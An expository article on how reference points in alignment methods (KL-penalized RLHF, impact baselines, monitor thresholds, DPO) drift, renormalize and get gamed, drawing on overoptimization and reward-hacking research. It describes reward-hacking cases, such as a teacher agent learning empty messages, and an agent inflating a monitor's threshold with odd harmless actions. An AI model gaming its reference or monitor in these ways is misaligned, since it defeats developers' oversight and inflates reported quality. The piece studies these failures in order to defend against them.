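# Moving reference points in alignment methods: how they drift and how they are gamed

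## Reference points and the ways they can move

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers and users intend. Good behaviour is hard to measure outright, and many alignment methods do not attempt it. They measure how far a system lies from something else that people already trust, or at least tolerate. That something else is the reference point. Methods that otherwise have little in common therefore share one quantity:

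d(current, reference)

This is the deviation of what is there now from what the method compares it with. Some methods subtract it from a score, so that a system in training loses points for straying:

score = task reward − β × d(current, reference)

The weight β sets how heavily deviation is penalised. Other methods compare the deviation with a limit, and raise an alarm or hold back a release when it goes over. Either way, the result depends on the reference as much as on the system. If d falls, the behaviour may have improved or the reference may have moved towards it, and we can't tell which from d alone.

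Four methods of this kind recur in alignment work. A company that trains a chatbot to be more helpful can keep a frozen copy from before the training, called the reference policy, and penalize the new version for answering too differently from it. An engineer can penalize a cleaning robot for any difference, such as a broken vase, between the current room and the room as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. This penalty is an impact measure, and the undisturbed room is its baseline state. A monitor on a company's network can flag any action by an AI agent that looks more suspicious than nearly all normal traffic. A developer about to release a model can ask how much danger it adds to that of models already on the market, which is its marginal risk.

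### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the reply, so the policy is the model itself, seen as a distribution over replies. A reward is a number that scores an action, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. The thermostat switches the heater at random at first and eventually learns a sensible rule.

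Nobody can write down such a rule for a good reply to an arbitrary question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by learning the reward from people. Developers first train a model on example conversations so that it follows instructions. They then ask people which of two replies they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the answers. Finally they optimize the first model against the scores of the second. In the standard version, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for statisticians, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

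P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A's reward is one point higher than B's, A is predicted to win about 73% of the time. Adding a hundred points to every reward wouldn't change these predictions, so the scale has no natural zero, and a reward has meaning only in comparison with another.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward. It approximates what the designers want, and hard optimization pushes the model toward replies where the approximation is bad. Lambert describes how the proxy reward usually keeps climbing while the real quality of the replies peaks and then declines. Models have learned to write long, confident answers that score well without helping more, and even to repeat rare words that the reward model overrates.

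This is where the reference policy comes in. Developers usually build the reward model from samples of the starting policy's replies, so its scores are most reliable near that policy. As *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a penalty for leaving the neighbourhood keeps the proxy accurate, at the price of limiting how much the policy can learn. The objective becomes

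maximize: average reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ reference policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the replies that the trained model gives. If the reference model answers a yes-or-no question "yes" half the time and the trained model answers "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Exchanging the two models gives 0.51, so the measure is not symmetric, and Lambert notes that practitioners call it a distance only for convenience.

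The direction of the KL divergence matters because the usual penalty is much larger for adopting replies the reference rarely gave than for dropping replies it often gave. If the reference answers "yes" and "no" equally often, a model that always answers "yes" incurs a penalty of 0.69 nats. A model that always gives a reply the reference gave once in a thousand times incurs 6.9 nats.

The KL penalty also leaves the proxy unchanged. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage a bad proxy can do, and notes that some recent large training runs succeeded without one.

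### How a reference gets its value

In most RLHF, the reference is fixed. Developers save a copy of the instruction-following model once and compare the model being trained with that copy until training ends. A fixed reference is useful because anyone can go back to it, but it becomes outdated as the model changes in the ways it should.

Some developers update the reference model on a schedule. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses the model fine-tuned on examples as the reference for the first round of training, and the checkpoint from the previous round as the reference for each later one. The reference stays fixed within each round. Other training methods reset it in the middle of a run.

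A monitor's reference often comes from recent data. Suppose an operator resets the alarm threshold every week so that it flags the most suspicious 1% of the past month's traffic. The reference then moves with the traffic, without anyone deciding that it should. The share of flagged actions also stays near 1% by construction, even if the whole month was worse than the one before.

The robot's undisturbed room is different again, because nobody ever observes it. Someone has to compute this counterfactual from a model of how the world would have gone, and the result changes with the model and with the moment from which the calculation starts.

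### What can go wrong

A reference can be wrong from the start. If the frozen chatbot already flattered its users, training penalizes the new version for flattering them less. If an intruder was active while the operator collected "normal" traffic, the monitor's baseline includes the intruder's activity.

A reference point can also drift, meaning that it moves gradually without anyone deciding to change the standard. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) observes that providers update their models under unchanged names, so an evaluator who uses "the model we tested last month" as a baseline may be comparing against a different model. The paper also cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data eroded a model's safety training.

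The system being judged can also influence its own reference. An agent whose actions feed into the monitor's calibration data could raise the threshold by producing many odd but harmless actions. The agent doesn't need to plan this. If training rewards a low d, it reinforces whatever lowers d, whether that is behaving better or moving the reference. Gaming means scoring well by moving the reference or by exploiting a flaw in it.

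Finally, renormalization occurs when past bad behaviour enters the reference and stops counting as a deviation. For example, if the operator recalibrates on a month that contains an undetected data theft, the next such theft looks more ordinary than the last. Drift can be harmless, since the reference may move in ways that do not matter, but renormalization hides the behaviour that the method was meant to catch.

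The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. Freezing the reference stops drift, most influence and all further absorption, but it makes an initial error permanent. A developer who replaces a bad reference to correct that error makes drift, influence and absorption possible.

### The ratchet

Renormalization can happen through steps that are each acceptable. Suppose a rule allows each new version of a system to be up to 10% worse than the last on some measure of harm, and every version uses the whole allowance. After n steps, the harm is 1.1ⁿ times its original level.

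| Steps taken | Harm relative to the previous version | Harm relative to the first version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 6.73 |

Every comparison in the middle column passes, yet the twentieth step ends 6.7 times worse than the start. A stricter allowance of 1% per step only delays the same deterioration to step 192. A second comparison, with the first version, reveals it. A rule that also forbids exceeding the original level by more than 50% would stop the sequence at the fifth step. The first version then serves as an anchor, meaning something that keeps the behaviour being judged from moving the reference.

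The calculation assumes that every step goes in the same direction and uses the full allowance. Random changes would partly cancel, but optimization is not random, and a process that gains from harm will tend to cause as much as the limit allows.

Measurement error further weakens the comparison with the last step. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* stresses that two test runs of an unchanged model can give different results, because the model's answers vary and the AI judges that grade them make mistakes. This noise can easily hide a 10% change but is much less likely to hide a 6.7-fold one.

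With KL divergence, the gap between the two comparisons can be wider. If the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of one shifts by 0.2 at each step, each curve is 0.02 nats from the one before. The twenty penalties from twenty steps add up to 0.4 nats, but the final curve is 8 nats from where it began. That is 400 times the divergence of a single step, because the divergence grows with the square of the shift.

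*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, includes a simpler statistic, the probability that two consecutive versions of a system treat the same request differently, for instance because the newer version answers where the older one declined. If each update changes the outcome for 2% of requests, then after twenty updates the system might treat 40% of requests differently from the first version, or none if later updates undid earlier ones. The statistic can't distinguish these cases. *RADE* advises testing each update on a persistent set of requests as well as on fresh ones, and the persistent set makes it possible to compare the system with its first version. *RADE* also warns that a nonzero value is not necessarily a failure, since an update may improve outcomes. Likewise, a system that has improved for two years will be far from its first version, so the comparison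 has to measure harm, or someone has to look at what changed.

### Two older accounts of the same worry

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the "shifting baseline syndrome" in a short 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Pauly observed that fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural state and measured later losses from there. The next generation started with smaller stocks and took those as its baseline. Each generation recorded a moderate decline, and the total loss went largely unrecorded. As a result, laws have ordered fisheries to rebuild stocks to the level of twenty years earlier, when heavy fishing had already depleted them. Only the declines of successive generations added together show the full loss, so the remedy resembles the second comparison in the ratchet.

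The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a different case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the book that introduced the "normalization of deviance". The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. Vaughan went through the original records and rejected the usual explanation that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken safety rules. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, recounts that the engineers had at first expected no damage to the O-rings. When damage appeared, they analysed it, reasoned that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and judged the risk acceptable. That judgement became the precedent for the next flight, and the boundary of acceptable risk widened step by step, although each decision seemed correct and routine to those who made it. Retro Report's *Lessons from the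 Challenger Tragedy* adds that NASA waived its requirements for the O-rings, so the written standard moved too.

By mid-1985 the rings were eroding on every flight. The engineers took the regular erosion as a sign that they understood the joint, because it was occurring as they had predicted. Outsiders later found it incredible that launches had continued. In the terms used here, the damage had become part of the reference and d had gone to zero. Vaughan found that the people involved had followed NASA's launch rules throughout, and she called the disaster a mistake rather than misconduct.

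Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply this to AI companies. They argue that each generation of models released without catastrophe widens the implicit safety baseline for the next. The comparison is reasonable, since companies are organizations with schedules and precedents, but the evidence is thin, as they acknowledge. It comes from three well-documented disasters, which can show how normalization works but not how often it ends badly. A company's revisions to its safety policy may also reflect learning rather than drift.

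The analogy fits training algorithms less closely. Vaughan's engineers interpreted evidence, and each safe return made them a little more confident. An algorithm that replaces its reference every thousand steps is following a schedule set by a programmer. It forms no belief that the new reference is safe, and it has no colleagues who might object, as several engineers did the night before the launch. Pauly described a problem of lost memory, but a developer can keep the original model and compare with it at any time. Outside evaluators face something closer to Pauly's problem, because a provider can withdraw the old version of a model and leave them nothing to compare with.

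The largest difference is that optimization exploits movement in the reference point, which makes the algorithm the harder case. When the reference moves towards a policy in training, the penalty shrinks, and the optimizer will use the extra room to increase proxy reward. A fish stock gains nothing when scientists lower its baseline, and neither Pauly nor Vaughan had to deal with a reference point under this kind of pressure.

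## What a fixed reference policy does and does not prevent

Freezing the reference policy is the simplest defence against the ratchet, but it doesn't settle how much bad behaviour a penalty on distance from that policy can prevent. Part of the answer follows from algebra, and experiments since 2022 have provided some of the rest.

### The objective and its solution

The KL-penalized objective from the previous section, E[r] − β × KL(policy ‖ reference), with E[r] for the average proxy reward, has an exact solution for each prompt:

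optimal probability of a reply = reference probability × exp(r/β) ÷ Z

The optimal policy gives each reply a probability equal to its probability under the reference times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Z cancels when we compare two replies. *GARDO* (2025), which applies the same objective to image generators, shows that the odds of one output against another under the optimal policy equal the odds under the reference times exp(reward difference/β). At β = 0.1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference gave the lower-scoring reply 22,000 times as often as the higher-scoring one, the optimal policy gives both equally often. At β = 1, the same advantage multiplies the odds by only 2.7.

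The strongest protection a KL penalty offers is that the trained policy will never give a reply that the reference never gives, whatever its reward. But if the reference gives two replies equally often, the proxy reward alone determines which one the trained policy favors. *GARDO* traces reward hacking to this case. For example, a frozen reference chatbot that is as likely to flatter as to answer carefully gives no protection against a reward model that overrates flattery.

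The solution also limits how far the optimal policy can travel. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, give a short derivation. The optimal policy scores at least as well on the objective as any other policy, including the reference itself. The reference incurs no penalty, so its score is just its average reward. Therefore

E[r under the optimal policy] − β × KL ≥ E[r under the reference]

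and, after rearranging,

KL ≤ reward gain / β

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy is within 10 nats of the reference. This bound applies only to the optimal policy, and Yamamoto and Kawahara point out that a trained model can exceed it if training goes on too long. The formula uses the gain in proxy reward, so an error that produces enormous scores loosens the bound. The bound also depends on keeping a single fixed reference, because k rounds that each start from a reset reference have the same optimum as one round at β/k, according to a calculation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*.

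Most RLHF code contains another comparison policy, which is easy to confuse with the reference. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, collects a batch of replies, then trains the model on them while comparing it with the "old policy", the copy that produced the batch. PPO clips the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies assign to each choice, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. This removes the incentive to change a choice's probability by much more than 20% on any single batch. The updated model then becomes the old policy for the next batch.

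The old policy therefore keeps moving. It limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can go. If a one-word reply starts at one in a million and each update raises its probability by the full 20%, it reaches 87% after 75 updates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note that clipping also slows movement away from the initial policy as a side effect. In their runs, this seemed to cause less damage than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

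### What a small budget permits

Developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, which amounts to a budget in nats. Suppose the reference behaves in some harmful way with probability q, one in a million. The cheapest way to raise this to a probability p keeps everything else in its old proportions, and costs

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

We can solve this for the largest p that a given budget allows.

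| KL budget (nats) | Highest probability of the behaviour | Increase over the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 12,000-fold |
| 1 | 9.5% | 95,000-fold |
| 10 | 76% | 760,000-fold |
| 13.8 | 100% | 1,000,000-fold |

The numbers are so high because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the increase in probability. Making the behaviour certain takes ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, and producing it a tenth of the time takes roughly a tenth of that. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 instead of a budget, the behaviour reaches a probability of one half when its reward is only 1.4 points higher than that of the alternatives.

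This is the most the constraint allows, but training may instead spread the 10 nats over many small improvements in tone and accuracy. It favours the rare behaviour only if that behaviour adds more proxy reward per nat than those improvements do.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, under some conditions, a policy can gain an unlimited amount of proxy reward per nat of KL divergence from the reference. The result applies when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose that, under the reference, the chance of a reply that the reward model overrates by more than t points is 1/t². For t = 1,000,000, the reference gives such a reply once in a trillion times. A policy that gives them once in 100,000 times raises its average proxy reward by at least 10 points, with a divergence of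 about 0.00015 nats. The rest of the time it behaves exactly like the reference, so its real quality hardly changes. With larger t, the same gain requires even less divergence.

When errors in the proxy reward are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, a small KL divergence permits only a small gain in proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are also independent of real quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises real quality without bound.

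To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable under the chat model Llama 2 that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from that model. Average reward would rise by only about 0.026 points, so the exploit was not worthwhile in this case. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. A developer can prevent the failure caused by heavy tails by capping the reward.

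Another weakness comes from how developers compute the penalty. They estimate the KL divergence from sampled replies and commonly clip the logarithm of the probability ratio so that a few extreme samples don't destabilize training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that clipping reduces the noise but introduces an error that more data does not remove. In the example above, a policy that has raised the rare behaviour to 9.5% has a log-ratio of about 11.5 on it. Clipping at 5 lowers the penalty from 1 nat to 0.39. The reduction is largest for replies that the reference almost never gave, which the penalty was supposed to discourage most.

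### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how real quality changes as a policy moves away from its reference. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

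In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. This is overoptimization. With s for the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves were

best-of-n: gold score = s × (a − b × s)

reinforcement learning: gold score = s × (a − b × ln s)

Here a describes the early gain and b the damage, and both depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at s = a/(2b) and returns to zero at s = a/b. Since s is the square root of the KL divergence, a developer who goes to four times the KL divergence at the peak loses the whole improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to 10 nats.

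In these experiments, a KL penalty made training settle closer to the reference policy, much as stopping early would have, but it did not change the gold score reached at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Changes unrelated to reward can add to the KL divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour a great deal. A KL limit that was safe for one training method may therefore be wrong for another.

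The pattern seen in GPT-3-era models also appeared in later work on methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) plots win rates for these methods, as judged by GPT-4, against KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula fits these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for reply length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

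Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in real quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in quality among the possible replies, K is the KL budget, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt.

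The formula describes a selection problem. The best of n draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the average, and a policy that always chooses it diverges from the reference by about ln n nats, so a divergence of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The preference data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies and carry no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant reply among those. A thousand times more comparisons therefore adds only ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, to the useful divergence. A developer who borrows a KL target from a project with much more preference data is likely to set the target too high.

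Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm of M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold score. A plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. They built their policies by selecting or reweighting samples from the reference policy, and left tests with trained policies and human judges to later work.

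None of this makes distance from the reference policy harmful in itself. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write summaries, with and without a KL penalty. They used two kinds of reward model, an ordinary one and one they had fine-tuned to give low scores to policies that exploit it while still predicting the human preferences in the data. A larger language model then compared each summary with one written by a person.

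| Reward model | KL penalty | KL from reference (nats) | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 9.2 | 40.2% |
| Ordinary | no | 192.6 | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | yes | 11.6 | 36.0% |
| Pessimistic | no | 114.0 | 40.8% |

The penalty was necessary with the ordinary reward model but made the result worse with the pessimistic one, where a policy 114 nats from the reference did as well as the best policy near the reference. The danger is moving to where the proxy is wrong, and distance from the reference only roughly indicates where that is.

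Tang and colleagues show that if the reward model was trained on the reference's replies, its average error under the new policy is at most its typical (root-mean-square) error under the reference multiplied by √(1 + χ²). The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of how far the policy is from the reference. It equals the policy's probability for a reply divided by the reference's probability, averaged over the policy's replies, minus one. For the policy that raises the one-in-a-million behaviour to 9.5% with a KL divergence of 1 nat, χ² is about 9,000 and the multiplier is 95. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.01 could therefore grow to 0.95, at a KL divergence that most developers would consider small.

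### Reward hacking relative to a reference

So far, overoptimization has meant a fall from the peak of a curve that can only be measured with a gold model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that also works when the best possible policy is unknown. They use the reference policy, which they call the base policy, at two points.

The reference policy first determines which proxies are reasonable, namely those that correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference. In the traffic simulation, the true reward is short commutes and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The reference also sets the threshold for failure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference. The trained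 traffic policy blocked the on-ramps with self-driving cars. Highway traffic sped up, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the true reward fell far below that of ordinary driving.

The definition makes sense for the developer, who has a reason to deploy the reference instead if the trained model does worse. But it also makes whether a model counts as hacking depend on the reference. If the reference earns a true reward of 50 and the trained model earns 60, the model has not hacked its reward. If the developer then adopts a reference that earns 70, the same model with the same replies counts as hacking. With a weaker reference, a real case of hacking can stop counting as one. The definition also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the reference, so a new reference can disqualify the proxy. Two papers' results on how often a method prevents reward hacking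 are therefore comparable only if the papers use comparable references.

Laidlaw and colleagues go on to prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

With ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. With the χ² of 9,000 from the rare-event example, the proxy gain would have to exceed 57 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. The paper recommends χ² as the penalty because it grows exponentially with the log-ratio of the two probabilities, while the KL divergence grows only in proportion to it.

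They also recommend comparing a policy with the reference by the situations it brings about as well as by its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in three of their five environments.

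| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy reward, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | not tried |

For a chatbot that gives single replies, penalizing actions is the same as penalizing situations, and χ² has only a slight advantage over KL. In the glucose simulation, the usual penalty prevented the disaster but did not improve on the reference policy. Each result is for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer who can't observe that reward would have trouble finding the right strength.

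A fixed reference policy is useful only if it is worth staying near. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the problem when it isn't. A strong penalty keeps the model close to a mediocre policy, while a weak one lets it exploit errors in the proxy reward. No value of the penalty coefficient β avoids both problems, which is one of the better reasons to replace a reference.

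### When the reference only imitates someone trustworthy

Even a good reference policy is usually an approximation. A pretrained language model, for example, predicts what people would write. We may trust those people, or at least trust them never to do certain things, but the penalty measures distance from the model's predictions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* whether keeping a policy close to such a model also keeps it close to the people the model imitates.

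Keeping a policy close to an imitator of a trusted person does not, in general, keep it close to the person, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. With ordinary distances, two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. But suppose the trusted person never takes some action, and the imitator assigns it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the trusted person from the imitator is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but because it takes that action 1% of the time, its divergence from the trusted person is infinite.

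Training does not correct this, because it minimizes the divergence in the other direction. It penalizes a predictive model heavily for assigning near-zero probability to something people do, but only slightly for leaving some probability on things they never do.

The paper's main theorem shows how an optimizer could use that leftover probability. It concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted person behaves and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that has predicted well so far, there is a variant that predicts the same behaviour until a particular event first happens, and from then on predicts whatever earns close to the maximum reward. Data from before the event can't favour one over the other. The variant gets less weight only because its program is longer, since it also has to describe the event,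 the reward and a search for a good policy.

If the extra length is 20 bits, the variant has about a millionth of the original's weight. The imitator must therefore assign a probability of at least about one in a million to reward-maximizing behaviour after the event. As in the rare-event calculation, switching to this behaviour adds at most about 13.8 nats of KL divergence in total, however long the behaviour continues. The argument holds whatever the trusted person is actually like.

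More training data helps surprisingly little. As the data covers more events, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complex to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

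The theorem shows that a dangerous policy exists within the KL budget, but not that training would find it, and nobody can run the idealized imitator. The conclusion also depends on near-maximal reward being bad, which Cohen and colleagues argue is true for agents that can take control of their own reward. The theorem does not imply that KL is the wrong measure. The paper also shows that a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies assign to any set of outcomes, would be worse even with a perfect reference. A 5% limit would let the agent move 5% of its probability to an action the reference never takes, which any finite KL budget forbids.

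### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in a real model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral played the student. A separate classifier rewarded the teacher from 0 to 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was also the reference policy. The agent had a fixed KL budget for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and it was designed so that it could not exceed this budget. An ordinary penalty with a constant β had failed in their attempts, because either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible by comparison, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing.

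With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which the classifier rated as neutral, worth a reliable 0.5 per turn. Short turns also left room for more turns, and the agent switched from double to single line spacing to fit more in. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences. After those, the transcript made further silence likely under Mixtral too, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent used the same strategy with moderate success, because the budget was too small to establish the pattern completely.

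GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained model's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agents' in 88.7%. It preferred the 10-nat agents' teaching to the 20-nat agents' in 82.3%. More optimization made the teaching worse, even though both budgets average less than a tenth of a nat per token.

Cohen and colleagues also roughly check whether the agent had stayed close to real people. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that happens in only about one in 22,000 conversations. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they're right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict.

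They also varied the length of the conversation while keeping the total KL budget constant, so longer conversations had a smaller budget per token. In longer conversations, empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. For a long-running agent, the total KL over the task is therefore more informative than the average per token, which can be misleadingly small.

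The evidence is limited. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a KL budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and they discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. That is defensible when the question is what well-optimized agents do, but one run in four at the smaller budget still did not show the effect at comparable strength. The reward was also deliberately crude. And as they acknowledge, silence is itself a simple behaviour, so the experiment does not test the theorem's claim that reward-maximizing behaviour tends to be simple. It does support the argument's claim about imitators, that an optimizer can push a predictive model into a simple and inhuman pattern with a small one-time increase in KL divergence.

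### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference. The idealized imitator averages over its hypotheses, so an action that is possible under only a few of them still gets some probability. Their alternative, a pessimistic imitator, keeps only the hypotheses that remain credible given the data and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose two hypotheses remain. Under one, the trusted person deletes the file 20% of the time and keeps it 80% of the time. Under the other, the person always keeps it. The pessimistic imitator assigns 0% to deleting and 80% to keeping, and asks a person for help with the remaining 20% probability.

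Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The parameter α sets how much weight a hypothesis needs to stay in the set. If α is small enough, the true description of the trusted person stays in the set forever, with a probability as close to one as the designer likes. When it does, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. If the person would never do something, a policy held to any finite limit can't do it either.

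The requests for help also become rarer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved in earlier work that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. An imitator that kept asking 10% of the time would add 0.001 to the sum at every step, and the sum would grow without limit, so the rate must fall towards zero.

Nobody can build this imitator yet, because it has to keep track of every computable hypothesis and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation. A developer could replace the full set of hypotheses with several separately trained models and use the lowest probability among them. But the guarantee fails if the set leaves out the true hypothesis, and models trained on similar data may all miss it for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models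 cover all the relevant possibilities. A policy that stays near what people would certainly do also gives up some of what a more capable system could achieve, and someone has to be available when it asks for help.

### Direct preference optimization: better than the reference and still wrong

So far, the reference has appeared in a penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF that needs no separate reward model, also uses it to determine when a training example has been learned. DPO starts from the exact solution, in which the optimal policy is proportional to the reference times exp(r/β), and solves for the reward r. The reward of a reply is then β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, plus a constant that is the same for all replies to a prompt. DPO substitutes this expression into the formula for human preferences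 and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

The training signal then depends on the difference between two margins. The policy's margin is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and the reference's margin is the same quantity for the reference. Each pair influences the update with the weight

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(β × (policy margin − reference margin)))

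Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight falls as the policy improves on the reference.

Suppose the reference prefers the bad answer by 20 nats, a margin of −20, and the policy has improved to −5. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18. The training signal has lost nearly two-thirds of its strength because the weight depends on improvement over the reference, but the policy still gives the bad answer about 150 times as often as the good one.

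Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction and find that the conditions for it are common. On a standard preference dataset, even the best of three reference models gave the rejected answer the higher probability in about 45% of pairs. In one comparison, a model trained with DPO gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 55.9% of evaluation pairs.

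These percentages need careful interpretation because length alone lowers an answer's log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens. A gap of 20 nats may reflect a few extra sentences more than a preference for bad content. But developers train on such pairs to make the model produce the preferred answer, and for that purpose the answer's absolute probability does matter.

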